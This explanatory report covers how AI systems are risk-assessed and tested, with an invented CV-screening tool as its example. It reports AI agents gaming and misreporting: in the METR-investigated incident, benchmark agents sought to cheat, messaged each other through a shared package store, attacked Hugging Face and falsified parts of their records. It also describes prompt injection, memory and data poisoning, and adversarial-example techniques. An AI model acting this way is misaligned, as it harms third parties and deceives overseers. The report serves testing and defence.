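Filling in the table makes it easier to see how attackers differ. The competitor sees a score for every CV, so they can learn by trial and error. The applicant sees only an invitation or a rejection, weeks later, and would have to practise on another model. A provider who shows applicants their scores, perhaps for transparency, would let them practise on the real one.

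Real attackers may not need sophisticated methods. Vassilev and colleagues describe a commercial detector of phishing pages, which are fake websites that steal passwords. Among 4,600 samples that the detector marked as uncertain, researchers found 100 that attackers had altered to fool it. The attackers used simple methods such as cropping, masking and blurring images. A provider who tested only with elaborate computer-generated attacks would not have tested for these methods.

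### MITRE ATLAS

ATLAS, a public knowledge base of attacks on AI systems, is more detailed and changes faster. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, runs it. Each tactic in ATLAS is an attacker's intermediate goal, such as gaining or keeping access to a system, and each technique is a way to achieve that goal. ATLAS links techniques to mitigations and to numbered case studies.

For example, an attacker can plant text in an AI agent's memory to influence later sessions. MITRE (2026) recorded this technique for OpenClaw under the tactic "persistence". The agent was vulnerable because it stored text from websites, users and add-ons together without marking the source of each. The mitigations included hardening the memory and keeping logs. A recruitment tool that starts afresh with each CV isn't exposed to this technique, so its provider could rule it out and note why. If the provider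 later lets the tool remember earlier applicants, the team can use the note to see what to reassess.

ATLAS also gives each technique a maturity level. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2025), a "feasible" technique has worked in research, a "demonstrated" one has worked in an exercise or demonstration on a realistic system, and a "realized" one has been used in a real attack. The OpenClaw investigation treats maturity "as a proxy for real-world likelihood". It is a weak proxy, because a technique that one criminal used once gets the same "realized" label as one that thousands use every day, and because all four of the OpenClaw cases came from security researchers.

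The catalogue is growing quickly. It had 66 techniques and 46 sub-techniques in September 2025, and 101 and 77 by August 2026, according to Expel's *What is MITRE ATLAS?*. That is an increase of more than half in total, presumably in part because more people are looking for techniques. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that MITRE has moved to monthly updates and added a filter for maturity. A provider who checks the catalogue only once a year will be working from an outdated list.

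Borrowing someone else's threat model is riskier than borrowing a catalogue. OpenClaw publishes a threat model based on ATLAS, and the project does not accept reports of prompt injection unless the attacker also got past a security boundary. That may be sensible for an agent whose main danger is what it can access. But in the recruitment tool, the attacker does harm just by raising the score, without getting past any such boundary.

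### From a list of dangers to a list of tests

Each danger should end up as a scenario specific enough that someone could test it. "Bias" or "prompt injection" alone is too vague. The list for the recruitment tool might start like this, with invented figures:

| Scenario | Cause | Applicants who lose out per year | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool rejects qualified applicants | Error | 200 | Recruiters read a random sample of rejected applications and count the qualified ones |
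| Hidden instructions raise scores | Attack | 60, or 600 if the trick spreads | Testers submit CVs with and without instructions and compare the shortlists |
| The supplier updates the model and scores shift | Accident | Not yet estimated | The provider rescores a fixed set of CVs after each update |
| Someone alters hiring decisions that the model will learn from | Attack | Not yet estimated | Testers alter a copy of the data, retrain the model and compare scores |
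| A competitor copies the tool's scoring | Attack | None | Testers with a trial account measure how closely they can imitate the scores |
| Test CVs take places in a real hiring round | Accident during testing | Not yet estimated | Staff submit a marked CV and check that no real shortlist includes it |

To get the 60, suppose 1% of the 20,000 applications carry hidden instructions, and 30% of those applicants reach a shortlist they would otherwise have missed. Then 20,000 × 0.01 × 0.3 = 60 applicants gain unfairly each year. If the shortlists have a fixed length, 60 others lose their places. For the errors, suppose 4,000 of the applicants are qualified and the tool wrongly rejects 5% of them, which is 200 people.

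So error does more than three times as much damage as cheating, at least this year. If the trick spread to 10% of applications, the 60 would become 600, though the success rate would probably drop a little as cheats began to push each other off the shortlist. At a 30% success rate, cheating does more damage than error once more than about 3.3% of applications carry instructions.

The 1% assumption is pessimistic. At the rates Zhang and colleagues found, only 8 to 23 applications a year would contain instructions, and 2 to 7 applicants would gain unfairly.

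### Can an attack have a probability?

The provider can estimate the 5% error rate from a sample, and the errors won't adapt to a new precaution. The figures for attacks are less stable because people react. Suppose the provider installs a filter that stops 80% of the hidden instructions that applicants use today. If applicants kept using the same instructions, the 60 successful cheats would fall to 12. But if someone on a careers forum describes a version that gets past the filter, the number will climb back towards 60. People's reactions can also reduce attacks. For example, a warning on the application form might halve the number of attempts before the filter catches anyone.

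A probability of attack applies to one set of precautions at one time. If there are *N* applicants, *a* is the share who attempt an attack, and *s* is the share of attempts that succeed, the expected number of successes is *N* × *a* × *s*. A new precaution can change both *a* and *s*, so multiplying last year's *a* by this year's *s* can give a badly wrong answer.

Many organisations avoid exact probabilities by using a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood on one side and severity on the other. Louis Anthony Cox showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that a matrix can rank a smaller risk above a larger one. For example, a matrix might define "moderate" as a yearly probability of 10% to 50% or a severity of 50 to 500 people harmed, and multiply the two ratings, with low counting as 1 and moderate as 2. An event with a 12% chance of harming 60 applicants is moderate on both scales,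 so it scores 4. An event with a 9% chance of harming 450 applicants is low on probability and moderate on severity, so it scores 2. But the expected harm is 7.2 applicants a year for the first event and 40.5 for the second.

Cox also found that a matrix can do worse than random choice when frequent events tend to be mild and rare ones severe, as is common. The three-level scales in MATRA have the same weakness. Van hamme and colleagues defend coarse scales as a way to limit the effect of subjective judgement, and they record every rating so that others can check it. These records make a mistaken rating easier to find, but they don't remove the weakness Cox found.

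One reply to these criticisms is to give ranges and report each scenario separately. The provider can report that hidden instructions help 2 to 7 applicants a year at the measured rate, 60 under the pessimistic assumption and 600 if the trick becomes popular. Experts can then discuss whether the rate of attempts might exceed 3.3% next year, which is much easier than guessing an exact rate.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine scenarios in which criminals use AI to attack other systems. It splits each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the chance of success and the damage per success. For one scenario, nine security experts estimated these quantities as ranges, discussed their disagreements and estimated again, which is called a Delphi study. A computer then drew values from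 the ranges repeatedly to produce a distribution of possible losses. A provider could use the same method for attacks on AI.

The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the size of the damage, than about probabilities of success. They would probably disagree in the same way about the recruitment tool, because testers can measure roughly how often hidden instructions work on it, but nobody can measure how many people will try them next spring.

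Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, but argue that numbers are still worth publishing because experts can then see precisely where they disagree. A rating in words can hide a disagreement, since two people can both say "high" when one means 60 applicants and the other means 600. Murray and colleagues also tried having language models play the experts. The models' answers gave similar probabilities to the humans' but often lower quantities, and expressed more certainty, so a provider who used models to save money could end up with ranges that are too narrow.

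### What incidents add, and what their records miss

Incidents can show developers that an attack is possible. ATLAS includes a case study of an attack on a foreign tax authority's facial recognition system, which caused losses of over $77 million, according to MITRE. In 2025 the company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. An outsider could send an email with instructions that made the assistant leak internal data, without the recipient clicking on anything. The flaw showed that this kind of attack, called indirect prompt injection, can work on a commercial product as well as in the laboratory. Microsoft fixed the flaw and reported no affected customers.

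It is much harder to learn from incidents how often things go wrong. CTID (2024), a MITRE research centre, explains that ATLAS mixes real attacks with realistic exercises. Counting its case studies therefore doesn't give the number of real attacks. Muhammad, Yow and colleagues (2025) point out in *CORTEX* that incident databases have no structured way of scoring risks. They built one from more than 1,200 recorded AI incidents, sorted into 29 groups of vulnerabilities. But incident databases don't record how many times people used similar systems without trouble, so a hundred incidents could mean that a product is dangerous or just that many people use it.

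Records also leave out attacks that nobody noticed. In the second half of 2020, the identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face recognition with masks, deepfakes and pictures of other people. That figure excludes any attempts it missed. According to prosecutors, a man in New Jersey later used wigs to get fake driving licences past the service, as part of a $2.5 million fraud.

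Testing can itself be dangerous. In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on a benchmark of hacking tasks, intending to keep them isolated from one another. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how agents, mostly those with impossible tasks, looked for ways to cheat and found that they could exchange messages through a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 agents communicated this way, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They seem mainly to have been trying to learn how the benchmark scored them.

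This was an accident from OpenAI's perspective and an attack from Hugging Face's. A threat model that listed only outside criminals would not have covered it. Analysts doing a hazard analysis of the test might have caught part of it, since they would have asked what happens when a task has no solution and what the agents can reach. That is easy to say in hindsight, though, and few people would have predicted the message board.

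The investigation also shows that even a detailed record can be incomplete. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts. They had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable, and earlier incidents were outside their scope. In about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, the agents had falsified small parts of the record. METR says that OpenAI could remove non-public information, but that it removed nothing important to the conclusions other than what the report notes.

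According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to establish which models were involved, under what conditions, which safeguards were active and what the root causes were. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months. Most incident records contain far less information. MITRE runs a scheme in which organisations share anonymised incidents. Anonymity probably encourages companies to report, but it can make it harder for outsiders to judge whether their own systems are similar to those involved.

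Some harms will never be recorded in a database. The 200 qualified applicants whom the invented tool wrongly rejects each year receive the same email as every other rejected applicant, so neither they nor the employer knows there is an error to report.

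## How is correct functioning tested?

A provider can count the qualified applicants its recruitment tool rejects only if someone reads rejected applications and decides who was qualified. Testers of ordinary software rarely have to make such judgements. A payroll program's specification gives the tax on each income, so a tester can calculate the right tax and compare it with the program's answer.

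### The missing answer key

Nobody can write a full specification for the recruitment tool, because its developers can't list in advance what would make every possible applicant suitable. The model's behaviour comes from training, not from rules a tester could read.

A test oracle is whatever a tester uses to tell right outputs from wrong ones, and the lack of one is called the oracle problem. *Machine Learning Testing* (2019), a survey of 144 papers, mentions that people sometimes call learned systems "non-testable" for this reason. *Software Testing for Machine Learning* (2022) describes one substitute, which is to run several systems on the same inputs and investigate wherever they disagree. But the systems may share an error. For example, two language models trained on similar text might both underrate applicants who write in their second language.

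In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested language models on pairs of CVs in which one applicant is clearly better, so that the test would not depend on recruiters' past decisions and the prejudices in them. They collected 186 job descriptions and had language models write CVs with exactly the required qualifications. They made weaker versions by removing some of these qualifications, and stronger versions by adding others the employer would like to see. Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, picked the better applicant in 96% of pairs, but many models did no better than 95%. Castleman and colleagues treat a high score as necessary but not sufficient, because these pairs are easier than many real decisions, where a recruiter often has to choose between someone with more experience and someone with a better degree.

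Even an automatic answer key can be wrong, and in both directions. Benchmarks for AI coding often reuse the tests that programmers wrote for their own projects. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* explains that these can be too strict, because a programmer wrote them to check one specific change and not every valid solution. They can also be too lenient. According to *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), project maintainers would turn down roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed. (The AI agents had no chance to revise their work after feedback, as a human programmer would.)

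### Held-out data and leakage

The basic method is to set some data aside before training and test the finished model on it. Developers usually split their data into three parts. They train the model on the first, choose between versions using the second, and keep the third, the held-out test set, for the final measurement. If information from the test set reaches the model or affects the developers' choices, which is called leakage, the score will usually be too high.

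*Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (Sharma, 2026) compared leaky and clean versions of the same tests on eight datasets. It measured AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case, such as a qualified applicant, above a random negative one. Guessing gives 50%. Copying a fifth of the test cases into the training data raised AUC by an average of 1.52 percentage points. The increase was 2.55 points for random forests, which can memorise individual cases, but only 0.65 for logistic regression, a simpler method.

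Developers can also cause leakage without copying anything. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) reports experiments on 2,047 datasets in which picking whichever of several models did best on the test data inflated AUC by 4 points on average. The paper also cites a continuing survey that had found leakage in 648 papers across 30 fields by mid-2024.

In recruitment, the same person may apply for several jobs and end up in both the training data and the test set. The provider should therefore split the data by applicant, not by application. Sharma's general rule is to split the data first, then use only the training part for every step that learns from data, including choosing features.

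A provider that builds on another company's language model has a harder problem, because it can't check what the model learned from. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 coding problems from real projects, used to be a leading benchmark, but Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now marks it as flawed, partly because models had seen some of the problems in training. It is therefore safer for the provider to test with new, unpublished CVs.

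Some testers look for leakage by rewording the questions, since a model that has memorised the answers should then do worse. But a drop in the score may partly reflect sensitivity to wording. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports that models also often get a reworded question right after failing the original.

### Which errors to count

Suppose recruiters read 2,000 randomly chosen applications without seeing the tool's scores and judge 400 of the applicants to be qualified. The provider then compares two versions of the tool. All the figures are invented.

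| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants wrongly rejected | 20 of 400 | 80 of 400 |
| Unqualified applicants wrongly shortlisted | 80 of 1,600 | 20 of 1,600 |
| Accuracy | 95% | 95% |

The two versions are equally accurate, but version B turns away four times as many qualified people. A tool that rejected everyone would still be 80% accurate. The provider therefore needs to report missed cases and false alarms separately and compare them with the harms it identified in the risk analysis. Version A is clearly better for the applicants, though recruiters would have to read more weak applications.

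The choice of measure often changes the result. Roth found that it altered the ranking of models on 31% of datasets. *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine* gives an example from hospitals, where models for predicting mental health admissions had reasonable overall results but missed many patients. A system can also miss many cases while raising many false alarms. Hundreds of US hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model to warn of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. When researchers tested it at a large academic centre, it missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis. It still raised alerts on 18% of all hospitalisations, according to *From Algorithm to Bedside*.

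Version A's error rate is 20/400, or 5%, but another sample of 400 qualified applicants would probably give a slightly different number. A common way to express this uncertainty is the Wilson interval. If *p* is the measured rate, *n* the number of cases and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the limits are

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

With *p* = 0.05 and *n* = 400, this gives an interval of about 3.3% to 7.6%. If 4,000 qualified people apply each year, the tool wrongly rejects about 130 to 300 of them. Halving the width of the interval would take about four times as many test cases, which means a lot more work for the recruiters. They already had to read 2,000 applications to find 400 qualified applicants, which takes 167 hours at five minutes each.

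The interval accounts only for chance differences between samples, not for recruiters having misjudged an applicant or next year's applicants being different. Some intervals understate even the chance differences. Roth checked a common way of calculating intervals when developers rotate the same data between training and testing, and found that the 95% intervals contained the right value only 55% of the time.

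Results for subgroups are much less certain because the samples are smaller. Suppose 40 of the 400 qualified applicants wrote in their second language, and the tool wrongly rejected 4 of them. That is 10%, compared with 4.4% for the other 360, but the interval for the 40 runs from 4% to 23%. The provider can't tell from this whether the tool is unfair to second-language writers. It should specifically collect more CVs from this group, since a random sample large enough to settle the question would take months to read.

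Providers can also test for unequal treatment with matched pairs. Castleman and colleagues gave models pairs of equally qualified applicants whose CVs suggested different races or genders, and let the models decline to choose. The models often chose anyway and picked some groups more than others. For software engineering jobs, some models favoured Black and women candidates, so a provider who tested only for bias against these groups would have missed this preference.

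### Calibration

A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often the predicted outcomes occur. If the recruitment tool gives each of 200 applicants a 70% chance of being suitable, about 140 of them should turn out to be suitable. If only 100 do, the tool is overconfident, even if it has ranked all the applicants in the right order.

Whether this matters depends on how the employer uses the scores. An employer who always opens the top 50 applications only needs the ranking to be right. One who opens every application scoring above 70% will open too many or too few if the scores are poorly calibrated, and may not know why.

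In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four AI systems in one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months after their introduction. All four had passed their tests beforehand, and nobody changed the models or thresholds. One system predicted which patients would need intensive care within a day. Its AUC was 0.82 in testing, 0.81 in the first six months of use and 0.78 after that. Over the same periods, its calibration slope, which should be 1 and falls when predictions are too extreme, went from 1.01 to 0.88 to 0.71. A hospital that watched only the AUC would have seen almost nothing wrong in the first six months. The other three systems also got worse, by different amounts.

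### Damaged inputs and new conditions

Test data are usually cleaner than the inputs a system receives in use. The provider can blur scanned CVs, remove pages or run files through an old converter, then check how many more qualified applicants the tool rejects. The applicants are the same, so the recruiters' original judgements can still serve as the correct answers as long as enough of each CV remains.

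Testing the tool on a different population takes more work, because someone has to judge the new applicants, and the result can be surprising. In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet, a famous collection of labelled photographs, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Every model they tried scored lower on the new set, by 11 to 14 percentage points. Roth takes this as evidence that years of reusing the old test set had inflated the scores. Recht and colleagues thought that the new images were slightly harder. If they were right, a slight, unintended difference between the test sets was enough to cancel years of apparent progress.

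### Changes that should not matter

Metamorphic testing partly gets around the oracle problem, because the tester doesn't need to know the right output for any input. The tester changes an input in a way that should have a known effect on the output, and checks for that effect. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) gives an example in which GPT-4 judged whether one sentence followed from another. GPT-4 changed its answer when the text was paraphrased, so at least one of the two answers was wrong.

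Here are some possible tests for the recruitment tool:

| Change to the CV | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Same facts in two columns instead of one | Same score |
| Same facts in plainer or more polished English | Same score |
| A different name | Same score |
| One more of the required qualifications | Higher score |
| Most of the relevant experience removed | Lower score |

The last two rows are necessary because a tool that gave every CV the same score would pass the first three tests perfectly.

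Suppose the provider converts 500 CVs to two columns, has someone check that no facts were lost, and submits both versions to the whole tool. Testing the whole tool matters because the extraction software may read straight across both columns, a likely source of errors that pasting the text directly into the model would miss. Suppose 30 applicants move across the shortlist cut-off between the two versions. The provider also submits the original CVs a second time, because a language model may not give the same output twice, and 10 applicants move. The layout therefore accounts for roughly 20 of the changes, or 4% of the applicants.

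Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, did this on a larger scale. They invented 102 applicants for 17 occupations and wrote each one's CV in five ways, including a padded version, a polished version, and one with damage typical of text extraction. An automatic check removed versions that had altered the facts. Each model scored the CVs one at a time, and Chen and Xiao compared the scores in pairs. Llama-3.1-8B was the best at recognising the stronger applicant, with 78% correct, but 29.6% of its decisions changed when both CVs in a pair were rewritten in the same style, as did 41.4% of Mistral-7B's.

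The percentages probably overstate the problem for a good modern tool, because these models are small and old, and a change from a tie to a slight preference counts as a changed decision. On the other hand, real applicants don't all switch to the same style at once. Two keyword-matching programs changed only 4% and 5% of their decisions, partly because the rewrites kept many of the key phrases. But they gave the stronger applicant the higher score less than half the time.

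Small changes in wording also move scores on general benchmarks. *The Wording Effect* (Thakur, An and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 500 problems from each of three benchmarks, with each problem reworded about 20 times on average without changing the answer. Phi-4 solved 93.4% of the school mathematics problems in their original wording. It solved 99.2% in at least one wording, but only 38.2% in every wording.

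Despite the 38.2%, Phi-4 may still do well on a typical rewording. A model with a 95% chance of solving each version of a problem, independently of the others, would get all 20 right only 0.95²⁰ ≈ 36% of the time. The result does show that Phi-4's errors vary between versions, so a correct answer to one version is limited evidence that it will answer the next correctly. The problem may be less serious for comparing models. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that paraphrasing changed accuracy but largely preserved the models' ranking.

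Metamorphic tests are easy to run in huge numbers, but a person has to check the failures. Cho and colleagues ran about 561,000 tests on three language models, and 18% failed. When they examined 937 failures by hand, only about 60% were real faults. In many of the others, the change to the input had altered its meaning. For instance, a program might treat "led a team" and "worked in a team" as paraphrases, but they mean different things to a recruiter.

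### Testing the tool with the people who use it

The tool could pass all the tests so far and the employer could still make bad decisions with it. Bean, Payne and colleagues, in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, showed how large the gap between a tool's test results and people's decisions with it can be. Doctors wrote ten medical scenarios, and 1,298 people in the UK had to decide what might be wrong and what to do. Some could use one of three language models, and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home.

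When the models received the full scenarios directly, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was worse than the control group. Part of the drop occurred because people left out information. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues examined closely, the first message contained only some of the necessary information. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about two-thirds of all conversations or slightly more, but many people then didn't include it in their answer. These models are now old, and newer ones may ask better questions. But neither standard medical benchmarks nor tests with simulated patients predicted the failures, so a provider would have to test newer models with real people.

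The recruiter is the human part of the recruitment tool. The provider could give recruiters a trial shortlist that includes a few weak CVs with high scores and count how many of the weak ones they reject. It could also add some strong CVs to the random sample of low-scoring applications and count how many of those the recruiters select. If they select almost none, the sample is a poor precaution.

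Agreement between human reviewers is not enough to show that their reviews are accurate, because they may all accept the same mistake. *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment in which 17 research staff reviewed doctors' notes with and without help from a system that searches the notes for side effects of cancer treatment. With the system's help, the median time per note fell from 428 to 242 seconds, and the reviewers agreed with one another far more often. They also got a note's labels completely right somewhat more often, but their accuracy on the severity of side effects did not clearly improve.

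The fallback also needs a test. Staff can disconnect the model during a trial hiring round and see what happens to the applications that arrive. If the software records a missing score as zero, it would silently reject everyone who applied during an afternoon outage.

### Trials in real conditions

In a silent trial, the system runs on live cases but nobody sees its output. *TRIAGE*, a review of how to assess medical AI, distinguishes this from an interventional trial, in which people use the output and researchers measure how their decisions change. A silent trial is safer and avoids biasing the comparison, because the system can't influence the people whose judgements are used as the correct answers. But it can't show whether users will trust the system too much.

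Gallifant and colleagues ran a three-month silent trial in 2025 of a system that detects side effects in doctors' notes. They measured it with F1, a score that reaches 1 only when a system misses no cases and raises no false alarms. On 263 held-out notes, the system had scored 0.92 for detecting current side effects. On 884 new notes in the trial, it scored 0.72 for current side effects and 0.79 for past ones. The comparison isn't exact, because the trial scores also cover judgements about the cause and the doctor's certainty. But the system had scored above 0.9 on those judgements in development, so the difference in measures probably explains little of the drop. Gallifant and colleagues attribute the drop to changes in how doctors wrote their notes and in the mix of patients.

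In a silent trial, the recruitment tool would score every application in a few hiring rounds while recruiters read them all as before, without seeing the scores. An interventional trial could then randomly assign some job openings to the tool and the rest to the old process. The provider would compare who reached the interviews in each group and have someone read a sample of the rejected applications from both. A small employer has too few openings for such a trial, so several would have to take part.

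### Testing again after each change

Earlier test results may no longer hold after a model is updated. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in 2025, the model became excessively agreeable. OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* explains that the offline tests had generally looked good and that the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Their approval was part of the problem, since people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a correct one.

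The provider of the recruitment tool should rescore its fixed set of CVs after changes to the model, the instructions or the extraction software. It should check individual applicants' scores as well as the average, because 20 new errors and 20 corrected ones cancel out in the average. It should also keep a second set of CVs in reserve, because after a year of adjusting the tool until the first set comes out right, good results on that set will be weak evidence that the tool works correctly.

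Tests after each change aren't enough, because the hospital systems Kopanitsa studied got worse without any change to the models. Their loss of calibration was more closely linked to missing and late data than to changes in the patients, though this doesn't prove that the data problems caused it. Such problems are visible at once, whereas the correct diagnosis sometimes took weeks to arrive. The provider of the recruitment tool could similarly track the share of CVs from which the software extracts little or no text. It would then learn of a broken converter the same day, long before anyone had reviewed the rejected applications.

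### What these tests reveal about attacks

Tests of correct functioning give the security team a baseline. If the scores on the fixed CVs shift when nobody has announced a change, the supplier may have updated the model or someone may have tampered with it, and investigators need to consider both. In May 2025, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and several partner agencies published joint guidance on AI data that covers both maliciously modified data and ordinary drift.

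An unchanged baseline is weaker evidence. Someone who poisons the training data can aim for a model that behaves normally except when a CV contains a particular phrase. Unless one of the fixed CVs contains the phrase, their scores will stay the same.

Good results on damaged inputs also don't show that a model can resist attack. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) tested versions of an image model on pictures with 15 common kinds of damage, such as blur and noise. The best version recognised 77.2% of them and the worst 50.2%, roughly in line with their results on clean pictures. But every version had little resistance to deliberately chosen changes. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026), an ordinary image model got 94.1% of clean pictures right, but only 0.7% after an attack that could change each pixel by up to about 3% of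 its range.

More random testing would do little to close this gap. The invented phrase that gives any CV a top score occurs by chance in one application out of 100,000, so a test set of 2,000 applications has about a 2% chance of containing it. The testers would have to search for it, as an attacker would.

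## How is a trained model tested against deliberate attack?

Testers who search for failures need a measure that depends on the worst change to each input. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the definition that most later work uses. A loss is a number that expresses how wrong a model's answer is. In ordinary training and testing, developers look at the average loss on unchanged inputs, E[*L*(*x*, *y*)], where *x* is an input, *y* is the right answer and E means the expected value. The worst-case loss is

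E[max *L*(*x* + δ, *y*)], with the maximum taken over all δ in *S*.

Here δ is a change to the input, and the allowed set *S* contains every change the attacker may make. The tester first finds the largest loss for each input, then averages these losses.

Suppose the loss is the error, in points, in the recruitment tool's score for a CV. Assume also that an applicant can submit the CV unchanged or use one of three rewordings that keep the facts the same. The figures are invented.

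| Applicant | Original CV | Rewording A | Rewording B | Rewording C | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 30 | 2 | 30 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The average loss on the original CVs is 2 points, but the worst-case loss is (3 + 30 + 3)/3 = 12. Almost all of the difference comes from rewording B of one CV. If the testers had left that rewording out of the allowed set, they would have measured a worst-case loss of 2.7 and probably passed the tool.

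For classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, testers usually report robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly when an attacker may change them. Accuracy on unchanged inputs is called clean accuracy.

### What the attacker may change

In tests of image classifiers, the attacker can usually change every pixel, but none by more than a small amount. A common limit is 8/255 of the brightness range, or about 3%, a change people barely notice. The results apply only to changes within the limit, so a model that withstands all of them may still fail if someone tilts the picture or puts a sticker on the object.

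In *AUTO-ART*, Talluri (2026) tested leading image models against several kinds of change and found a 23.5-percentage-point gap between their average and worst-case robustness. A provider who tests a model only against the kind of change the model was trained to resist will therefore get a result that overstates its robustness.

The allowed set can also be too large. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) attacked their own best classifier and showed people some of the images that had fooled it. They estimate that people would get only about 90% of attacked images right, because the rest no longer fit their original labels. One picture of a horse no longer looked like a horse. To score 100% on this test, a model would have to give some images labels that people reject.

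Choosing an allowed set is harder for files and text. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) point out that a malicious file that still does its damage is still malicious, however many bytes its author changes. They count the changed bytes anyway, because the number gives some idea of how hard the attack is. For CVs, testers could allow any rewording that keeps the facts the same, plus any text that recruiters can't see.

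### What the attacker knows

White-box testers, who know everything about the model and any defence, usually guide their search with gradients, which show how the loss would change if each part of the input changed slightly. A program repeatedly makes a small change that raises the loss and, if necessary, brings the result back inside the allowed set. Letters and bytes can't change by tiny amounts, so for these the program uses gradients to choose promising substitutions and then tests them.

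The search can miss the worst change. To test this, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of five images. For each image, all the searches ended at similar losses. This suggests that the search rarely misses a much worse change, though it can't rule out a few isolated exceptions.

Black-box testers have to rely on queries or on attacks developed on a substitute model. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) tested the substitute approach with a technique from 2016. They used freely available image models to alter photographs of ten celebrities so that a model would mistake each person for one of the other nine. They showed the 90 altered pictures to four commercial models, which failed to recognise the real person in 84% to 96% of cases and named the intended wrong person in 22% to 54%.

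Pictures with a lot of text were harder to alter successfully, presumably because the models could read the words. If the recruitment tool read scanned CVs as images, it would probably be harder to fool this way than a face recognition system.

A provider may think that attackers have only black-box access when they have much more. Gmail uses a model called Magika to identify the type of each attachment and send it to the right virus scanner. Google had published Magika, and Nasr and colleagues found that the version in Gmail had the same parameters, so anyone could have prepared a white-box attack. By changing 13 bytes of a malicious file, they got Magika to misidentify it in 90% of cases. The provider of the recruitment tool should assume white-box access if the tool uses a language model whose parameters are public.

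Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Never compromise with vulnerabilities*, recommend testing high-risk systems against both white-box and black-box attacks. Comparing the results can also reveal a faulty test. A white-box attacker knows everything a black-box attacker knows, so their attack should work at least as well. If it doesn't, the white-box search has probably got stuck.

### The defences that hid the gradient

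*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences that researchers thought could withstand white-box attacks, all from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven worked by making the gradients useless. Some included a step like rounding, which has no useful gradient. Others changed the input at random, so the gradient pointed in a different direction each time. Others used such a long chain of calculations that the gradient shrank to almost nothing or became extremely large. Inputs that fooled the model still existed, but the standard search could no longer find them.

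Athalye and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence. For example, they replaced a rounding step with a smooth approximation when calculating gradients, and they averaged over the random changes. Of the seven defences that hid their gradients, six failed completely and one failed partly, even though the attacks stayed within the limits that each defence's designers had set. Four of the models had 0% accuracy under attack. The two defences that didn't hide their gradients both used adversarial training, in which developers train a model on attacked inputs. A model trained this way by Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy under attack.

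The study also lists signs that a test has gone wrong. One is that random guessing finds failures that a gradient search misses. Another is that allowing larger changes to the picture doesn't make the attack more successful. An attacker with no limit on the size of the changes can replace the whole picture, so a success rate below 100% in that case means that the attack isn't working properly.

After this, researchers began to expect adaptive attacks, which testers tailor to the specific defence. But the designers of a defence may not try very hard to break it. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen more defences whose designers had already tried adaptive attacks on them. No single strategy would have worked against all thirteen, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that designing adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

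AI agents have since automated part of it. In *AutoAdvExBench*, a benchmark from 2025, the strongest group of agents broke 87% of the defences written as exercises and 37% of the real ones. Those agents used models that are now old, and newer ones would probably break more.

### Standard attacks and the RobustBench ranking

Because adaptive attacks take so much work, testers usually start with a standard suite. The best known, AutoAttack, combines three attacks that use gradients with one that uses only queries. An image counts as robust only if all four fail against it. According to Talluri, when AutoAttack's designers ran it on more than 50 defended models, robust accuracy was lower than previously measured in all but one case, often by more than 10 points.

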